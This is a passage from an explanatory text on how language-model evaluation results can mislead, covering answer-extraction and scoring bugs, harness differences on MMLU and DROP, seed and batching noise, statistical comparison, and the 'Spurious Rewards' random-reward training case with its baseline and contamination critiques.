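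The required format can also affect the reasoning. A team at Alibaba, Qwen Pilot (2026), used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model (one without conversational training). The model already tended to put final answers inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, and its reasoning became less stable when the prompt required "Answer:" instead. The team also found runs in which the model reached a correct result, began to double-check it and ended with a wrong one. An extractor would mark such a run right if it took the first answer and wrong if it took the last.

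### How better formatting can look like better mathematics

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a mathematics test, but the harness can read only 70% of its answers and marks the rest wrong. The score is

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42%

A researcher then trains the model on solutions that all end in the format the harness requires. The model learns the format and no mathematics. It still solves 60% of the problems, but now 98% of its answers are readable:

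0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588, or about 59%

A researcher can report a gain of 17 points even though the model is no better at mathematics than before. Some published gains from reinforcement learning rest on baselines that researchers scored too low, which can happen when the scoring code fails to read the model's answers.

Multiplying the two figures assumes that they are independent, so that an unreadable answer is as likely to be right as a readable one. That may be false. If the model writes unreadably only when it is lost, all the unreadable answers are wrong anyway, and the score is 60% both before and after training. If all the unreadable answers are right, the score rises from 30% to 58%. The same improvement in readability can therefore produce an apparent gain of anything from zero to 28 points. The exact formula is

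score = share solved × share of correct answers that the harness can read

This still leaves out wrong answers that a loose extractor marks right.

### Three programs for the same test

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the use of different programs to run MMLU. The leaderboard used one from EleutherAI, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the original code from the test's creators at Berkeley. Hugging Face also tried a third program, Stanford's HELM.

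All three put five solved examples before each question, but they scored the answer differently:

- The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. A model could score even if its most probable next word was none of the four.
- HELM had the model produce its answer and required the right letter.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and its text.

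Comparing the probabilities of complete answers can favour short ones, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the question about the financial crisis, option A has 12 words and option D has eight. If each word were one token with a probability of 0.5, option D would be 16 times as probable as option A just because it is shorter. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens reduces this bias.

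| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The choice of program changed the ranking. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by four points on EleutherAI's harness but lost by nearly eight on the original code. Adding a constant to every score would not have fixed the leaderboard, because the strong models scored lower on EleutherAI's harness than on the original code, while two models that were near chance on the original code scored seven or more points higher on the harness.

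The scores from the original code and HELM are within 2.4 points of each other for every model in the table, so comparing complete answers was probably the main cause of the gap, although EleutherAI's prompt also lacked the line that named the subject. None of the programs had an obvious bug, but someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and measured 48.8% would have looked for a training error that didn't exist. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their harness to match the original code.

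Even after that fix, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers were still using non-standard prompts to get their MMLU scores, which made the scores hard to compare.

Even the final conversion of a score can go wrong. The leaderboard rescaled scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, so that guessing would give zero, assuming that every question had ten options. The user ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have fewer. If those all had four options, guessing would give 12.55% instead of 10% before rescaling, and about 2.8 instead of zero after.

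### Correct numbers that scored zero

Later in 2023 the leaderboard added DROP, a test in which a model reads a paragraph and counts, sorts or calculates to answer a question about it. The vast majority of models scored below 10 out of 100. Models that did well on other tests should generally have done well on DROP too, but only a few did. Hugging Face's post about the scores, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, reports two faults.

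One bug was in how the scoring code normalized answers. For one question, the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", a blank line and then "Passage:", copying the layout of the examples in its prompt. The code converted the correct answer to "10.0". But it didn't split words at line breaks, so it treated the model's "10" and "Passage" as a single word and left the number unchanged. A later step separated them, but the number was still "10", which didn't match "10.0".

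The other fault was that the harness ended each answer at the first full stop, which is also the decimal point, so a model about to write 12.25 was cut off after "12". No model got a decimal answer right.

Ending generation at the full stop also hurt good models in particular. They followed the layout of the examples closely, so after answering they began another passage and continued until its first full stop. The main metric, F1, compares the words in the output with the words in the answer key and penalises extra ones. If the key is one word and the output has 12, including the right one, F1 is 2/13, or about 15%.

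Hugging Face instead cut the stored outputs at the first line break and recomputed the scores. The new scores agreed well with the other tests, but this method couldn't restore the missing decimals. Fixing the scores properly would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. Hugging Face removed DROP three weeks after adding it.

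EleutherAI's harness followed the official DROP code, which had been public for a couple of years, so closely that a researcher comparing the two would have found that they agreed. Breaking the results down by answer type was more useful, because lack of ability doesn't easily explain a score of zero on every decimal answer.

### Rescoring 3,751 models

The leaderboard's mathematics test had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to end each answer with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In September 2024 a user, SandInTheDunes, noticed that the conversational version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored much worse than its base model. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user passed on a report that the harness was counting correct answers as invalid.

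The maintainers agreed that the answers were good but kept the rule. They argued that following a format shown in examples matters to users, for instance when a program has to read the output. That skill is reasonable to test, but reporting it as a mathematics score on a leaderboard will mislead anyone comparing models' mathematical ability.

Five months later they had changed their minds. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company rescored all 3,751 models it had ever tested, using a better program for reading mathematical answers. The old program had failed in several ways:

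| Step | What the model wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A correct answer in `\boxed{}` | The program looked only for the set sentence |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The program kept only the 0 |
| Conversion | 100%, a matrix or a range of numbers | The program couldn't read it |
| Comparison | 0.333333, where the key had 1/3 | The program didn't allow for rounding |
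| Comparison | k = 1, where the key had 1 | The program didn't treat them as equal |

The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in boxes. Some models gained nearly 90 points on one of the algebra sections, and many rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, though the top four stayed the same. Hugging Face first noticed the fault because Qwen's scores were unusually low compared with the developer's own figures.

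The new program could also be wrong. Hugging Face's table of repaired examples gives the new reading of a boxed 41 as 4, though this is presumably a misprint.

Some researchers now use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key, since a model can recognise that "sodium chloride" and "NaCl" are the same thing. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on about 4,000 human-marked answers to expert-level science questions. Given only the final answer, the specialised checker xVerify-9B-C agreed with the human marks 89% of the time overall and 96% in chemistry. Specialised checkers tended to reject correct answers, while general-purpose models were more inclusive but less consistent. An 11% error rate is larger than many of the improvements that papers report, although errors that affect both models in a comparison equally may partly cancel out.

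### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported a surprising failure in reasoning models. Critics replied within days that the group had measured something else. The group had tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disc. They ran 25 attempts per puzzle size. A program extracted the list of moves from each output and a simulator carried them out, so one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

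Accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain puzzle size, around eight discs for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objects that the Apple group tested models on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, and nobody has answered this objection. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple group tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the puzzle can't be solved with that boat for more than five pairs. Any solver would have scored zero on those puzzles,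 so the models' zeros don't measure their ability.

Lawsen's other main objection was that models ran out of room, or stopped early to avoid writing out a long list. Early versions of his comment assumed that a model repeats its whole list of moves at every step. The Tower of Hanoi would then exceed the 64,000-token limit at about seven discs, close to where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At ten tokens per move, the final list takes

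- about 2,550 tokens for 8 discs (255 moves),
- about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs (4,095 moves),
- about 82,000 tokens for 13 discs (8,191 moves).

The limit therefore rules out 13 discs but doesn't explain failures at eight. Lawsen kept his conclusion and argued that the models stopped before reaching the limit.

Lawsen credited Claude Opus with writing most of the comment, and *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes him as saying he intended it as "obvious satire". Its point about River Crossing was still correct, but its token arithmetic was wrong in a way that happened to fit the result.

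In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They said six pairs need a bigger boat, which changes the River Crossing puzzle's structure. They also answered the argument about length. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, so the models were making errors rather than stopping early. In River Crossing, most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

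Other groups' results support part of each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which kept each output short. It still struggled at around eight discs. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models wrote out complete solutions for up to eight discs, and the length limit never cut one off. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini could solve River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Apple hadn't tested Gemini, so this doesn't show that the models it did test would have done as well.

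Small errors adding up would also explain the sudden drop in accuracy more simply than a limit on reasoning. If a model gets 1% of its moves wrong, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That gives 73% for five discs, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move. The real error rates weren't constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, and it sometimes failed earlier with 12 discs than with 10. Small errors could still account for most of the fall.

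Shojaee and colleagues tested whether unlucky random choices were the main cause of failure by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The model then failed at eight discs instead of nine, so they weren't the main cause. This doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable move can also be wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much depends on the error rate per move. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right move has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, the right move wins with probability

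1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If errors are independent, a *p* of 0.99 and a lead of three votes give an error rate of about one in a million per move and a 34% chance that the whole solution is perfect. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The researchers divided the task into single moves themselves, so their result doesn't show that a model could manage such a task in one long output.

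Lawsen reported very high accuracy when he asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of a list of moves, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such code is probably in the training data, so writing it isn't evidence of reasoning. Both points are fair, and they suggest that "can the model solve the Tower of Hanoi?" is too vague a question. Later studies are more specific. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt and has the model write every move and the position after it, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the discs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures how many simple steps a model can carry out in one turn. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out more than about six steps.

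The Apple result still shows that reasoning models from early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of easy moves, well before they reached their token limit and even when the prompt gave them the procedure. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs are not valid. The claim about fundamental barriers to reasoning was an interpretation, and errors that add up over hundreds of moves explain much of the same evidence.

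### When the key is wrong

Wrong answer keys limit how high even a perfect model can score, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. The update, which *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* accompanied, addressed errors in 42% of all the test's problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. An error in a problem doesn't always change its answer, so the share of wrong keys may be lower than 42%. Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI keeps the problems private to prevent contamination, so few outsiders can find mistakes in them.

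### Signs of each fault

Most of these faults are visible in the raw outputs or in scores broken down by question type, but usually not in a single overall score.

| Fault | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Trailing space in the prompt | The four answer letters together get very little of the model's probability |
| Doubled start token | The list of token numbers begins with the same number twice |
| Missing assistant marker | Outputs continue the question or add another option |
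| Another model's template | Pieces of the markers appear in the outputs, or the model doesn't stop after answering |
| Length limit too low | Many outputs have exactly the maximum length, mostly on hard questions |
| Answer in an unexpected format | The harness finds no answer in many outputs, or a conversational model scores far below its base model |
| Extraction too loose | The harness gives marks to outputs whose final sentence has a different answer |
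| Faulty normalization | One whole type of answer, such as decimals, scores zero |
| Unsolvable problem | Every model scores zero, including those that solve slightly smaller versions |
| Wrong key | Several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer |

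## Seeds, small test sets and the best of several runs

A surprising score can be luck even when the code, data and scoring are all correct. The score depends partly on the random seed used in training. It also depends on the words the model happens to pick during the test, so the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The test questions are a sample too, and other questions might have suited the model better or worse.

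Repeating one part of an experiment averages out the luck in that part only. A researcher who asks the same model the same questions 50 times will know precisely how well it does on those questions, but she still won't know whether she got a lucky training run or how the model would do on different questions.

### Thirty questions

The standard error of a score measures how far it typically falls from the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right,

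standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

AIME'24, a test used in many papers on reasoning models, has 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9.1 percentage points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a 10-point gain, which would look impressive in a paper, means solving three more problems. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests printing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

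The formula often underestimates the standard error. It assumes that the questions are independent, but the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large.

The formula can understate uncertainty on very small tests. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves 30 problems out of 30, yet a model that fails nearly 10% of such problems would get a perfect score one time in 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too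 small.

### Choosing the best run

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of the 30 problems, so that a run is like tossing 30 coins. Its scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. If a researcher runs the test five times and reports the best score, that score will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10.6 points too high.

Reruns vary less than the formula predicts, because some problems are so easy or so hard that the model gets the same result every time. DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, while the formula gives 8.3. The remaining variation comes from the choice of questions. Because variances add, its standard deviation is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.8 points, and rerunning the model on the same questions doesn't reduce it.

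Choosing the best run still pays well with a standard deviation of 4.8 points:

| Runs to choose from | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 |

The winner's curse also applies when the runs test different variants of a method. If a researcher tries 20 variants that have no effect and compares the best one with a baseline she ran once, she should expect a gain of about nine points. The easiest way to expose this is to run the winning variant a few more times and ignore its original score.

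In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make such a split, so someone looking for a large difference could find one. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers that Henderson's group reviewed had used more than five seeds, and some reinforcement learning papers reported the average of only their best runs.

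### Which reasoning gains survived

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many groups published small models that they had trained to reason better about mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked how many of the reported gains would hold up. The original evaluations were hard to compare. Some groups had run AIME'24 once and others 64 times, and they had used different temperatures. (Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

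Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured the noise by running nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each on AIME'24, on AMC'23 (40 competition problems) and on MATH500 (500 problems), changing only the random seed used to sample the output. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. The paper describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but the largest standard deviation for AIME'24 in its main results is 8.9, so the bigger figures are probably the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

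Other settings mattered about as much. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

They then retested the published models on the same kind of machine, using the best settings for each model. They ran the small tests ten times and the larger ones three times. The table shows some of the models made by training R1-Distill 1.5B further with reinforcement learning. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

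| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on competition mathematics, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also found none from STILL-3 or from Light-R1, a larger model that scored 53.0%, compared with 52.3% for the model it started from. They judged that only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the tests.

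STILL-3 is a closer case than that verdict suggests. If sampling at test time is the only source of random variation, its 6-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, which ten runs of each model would seldom produce by chance. But the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems. The training may have suited the 2024 problems in particular, which is how the paper interprets this pattern in several models. With only 30 problems a year, the 2024 set may also have favoured STILL-3 by chance.

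Many other gains were far too large to be noise. OpenThinker, trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, up from 12.3% and 7.3% before that training. Open Reasoner Zero, trained from a base model by reinforcement learning, beat the developer's own conversational version of that model on five of the six tests. Reinforcement learning also raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another base model, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Reruns can show that gains like these are real, but not what caused them.

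### Training the same model again

All those reruns used finished models. Few groups repeat the training, which takes much more compute. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the training data for several weeks and made five more versions of it. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions.

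The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training method that the researchers had been trying to explain, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Part of the gap may be due to formatting, since the worst model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, while the others left it out on 10% and 3%.

The number of training runs that each method needs, for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 0.05 threshold, is roughly

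*n* ≈ 2 × (3.24σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs. With their σ of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either. Three runs also give only a vague idea of σ, and its 95% confidence interval went from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other projects may have much less of this noise. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two reinforcement learning runs with different seeds finished within 2.1 points of each other on every test but one, where they were 4 points apart. But two runs can agree by luck, so a group has to measure its own noise to know how large it is.

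### Why a fixed seed can still give different answers

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable next token, so the seed has no effect at test time. The same prompt should therefore always give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

The reason is the same rounding that makes sampling and training programs disagree about one model. A graphics chip may add numbers in a different order when it processes more prompts at once, which changes the rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two outputs diverged from that point on, and a reasoning model's outputs can drift further apart over thousands of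 tokens.

Someone who uses a model through a company's servers can't control this. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that outputs vary mainly because the load on the servers varies. The number of prompts in a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at the time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They ran texts through a small model twice one at a time, the second time as a control, and then in batches of 32. The two solo runs agreed perfectly. Batching changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the top tokens were nearly tied in probability. If such changes were independent, a 250-token answer would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one. When a model wrote out solutions to school mathematics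 problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between solo and batched runs.

A researcher can easily miss this, because running the same batch twice gives identical output, so the system looks deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed nothing for texts of 512 tokens, but for texts of 384 tokens it made a difference in batches of 8 or 16, though not 32.

The effect on scores can be large. Yuan and colleagues tested models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. In bf16, a compact number format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. On MATH500, more than 90% of its outputs differed between set-ups, but the standard deviation of the score was only about 1 point, because gains and losses mostly cancel out over 500 problems. In FP32, a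 more precise format, only 2.2% of the MATH500 outputs differed and the AIME'24 score didn't change. FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16.

Repeated runs of an agent have even more chances to diverge, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, while papers often claim progress from gains of 2 or 3 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, and Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

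Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise because it changes what the score measures. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly from one third to 100%. Its average score is 67% with normal sampling but 75% at temperature zero, because it now always gets a question right if it was previously right more than half the time. Miller recommends leaving the temperature unchanged and averaging the scores of several answers to each question.

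### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, a researcher can cancel out much of the luck in the choice of questions. Suppose model A gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 630. If the researcher treats these as two separate scores, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so B's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance.

In a paired comparison, we instead compare the models question by question. Suppose both models are right on 560 questions and both are wrong on 330. We can ignore these when judging which model is better. Of the other 110 questions, only A is right on 40 and only B is right on 70. If the models were equally good, each of the 110 would be like a coin toss, with 55 expected for each model and a standard deviation of about 5.2. B's 70 is nearly three standard deviations above that, so the same 3-point lead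 is now good evidence that B is better.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the benefit of pairing and averaging for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Pairing needs no extra runs, provided someone has kept the result for each question and not only the totals.

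Pairing the questions doesn't remove the luck of the training seed. A paired test on Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first two models, which scored 76.2 and 68.7, would very probably show a significant difference. That result would be correct, because one model really is better at those questions, but both models came from the same method. To compare two methods, a researcher has to train several models with each and check that the difference between the methods is large compared with the differences between models trained with the same method.

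### What more seeds cannot settle

More seeds are worth running when the result might be due to luck in training or sampling and the expected effect isn't tiny compared with the noise. They don't show whether the result depends on which questions are in the test set. If model A always gets 50 of 100 questions right and model B always gets 52, a thousand reruns will give the same 2-point gap, but another 100 questions might reverse it.

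More runs also don't help with a bug or any other fault that all the runs share. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found an apparent loss of about 3 points in common-sense reasoning after fine-tuning, and it appeared in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. The models seemed to be forgetting old skills as they learned new ones. When they asked the same questions again but restricted the form of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Twelve more training runs would presumably have shown the same loss.

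## A worked case: random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In May 2025 a group based mainly at the University of Washington reported that a language model did much better on a mathematics test after training that rewarded its answers at random. Several other groups have since offered explanations, including a baseline that was too low, test questions in the training data, and a real effect that means less than it seemed to.

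### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
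3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens in answers with a positive value more probable and the tokens in the other answers less probable.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the comparison in step 2 with a coin toss. Right and wrong answers then have the same chance of a reward, so training shouldn't push the model towards either. This holds even for a model that is usually right, because most of the answers penalised in step 3 would be right, just like most of the rewarded ones.

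Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had already given extra training in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

Even rewarding wrong answers raised the score, by 24.6 points in the first release of the paper and 24.1 in the next. Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving it again. When they announced the work, they wrote, "Our findings shocked us."

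A bug could explain the result, perhaps one that let the real rewards through, but the group's own tests make this less likely. They varied the chance of a reward from 70% down to 0.1%, and the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points every time. When they set the chance to zero, the score didn't change, as expected, because GRPO learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-reward training in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also saw a clear rise.

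The exact size of the gain was less stable. Co-author Nathan Lambert put it at 15.8 points in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, which Interconnects published with the first release.

### A starting score of 49% or 64%

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's own figures or with the retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the untrained model's score was much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly.

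For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% before any training, about 15 points more than Shao and colleagues. The choice of baseline changes the gains a great deal:

| Reward used in training | Score after training | Gain over the reported baseline (49.4%) | Gain over the retested baseline (64.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
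| Incorrect answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

With the higher baseline, random rewards give less than half the gain of correct ones, and rewarding the format gives none.

The auditors suspected ordinary faults in how the papers had tested the untrained models: the wrong prompt format, code that failed to read correct answers, an unsuitable temperature, too low a limit on output length, and no worked examples in the prompt. With any of these faults, a model that has only learned to format its answers better can appear to have improved at mathematics.

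The last column of the table mixes two test set-ups, so it isn't a clean measurement. If the better set-up also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the gains would be as large as Shao and colleagues reported. Such an increase seems unlikely, because Shao and colleagues' 78.5% for correct rewards is in the range that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for other groups' trained versions of this model. The original set-up therefore seems to have lowered mainly the untrained model's score.

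The Spurious Rewards team responded to the question of baselines in a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, where they wrote that their results held across several prompts. The same post shows that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. That is only two points below the score after training with random rewards, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of 500 problems.

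Wu and colleagues found that the chat template explained much of the apparent gain. Because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, it scored far lower when they wrapped the questions in the official template. Training with random rewards mostly raised its score to what the untrained model could already get without the template. Since this group ran the training itself, its comparison is better evidence than one between scores from different papers.

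### Problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues also suspected that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, so they gave the model the first part of each problem and asked it to continue. One problem asks how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the right answer, 7, while Meta's Llama3.1-8B, given the same words, made up a different question.

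They ran this test on all 500 problems, showing each model the first 60% of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, neither model completed any. These results are very hard to explain without contamination.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems, more than the 49.4% Shao and colleagues measured when the model was given the whole problem. Wu and colleagues gave credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in the output, which is more generous than usual, but the comparison still suggests that 49.4% badly understated what the model could do.

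Contamination doesn't prove that memory caused the gain. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that nobody could have seen before, by randomly combining whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The model trained on 700 problems of a given length, and they tested it on 300 others. The answers were long decimals such as 6490.42220471333, which the model would almost never match exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

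reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the right one. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75, and an answer of 250 earns nothing.

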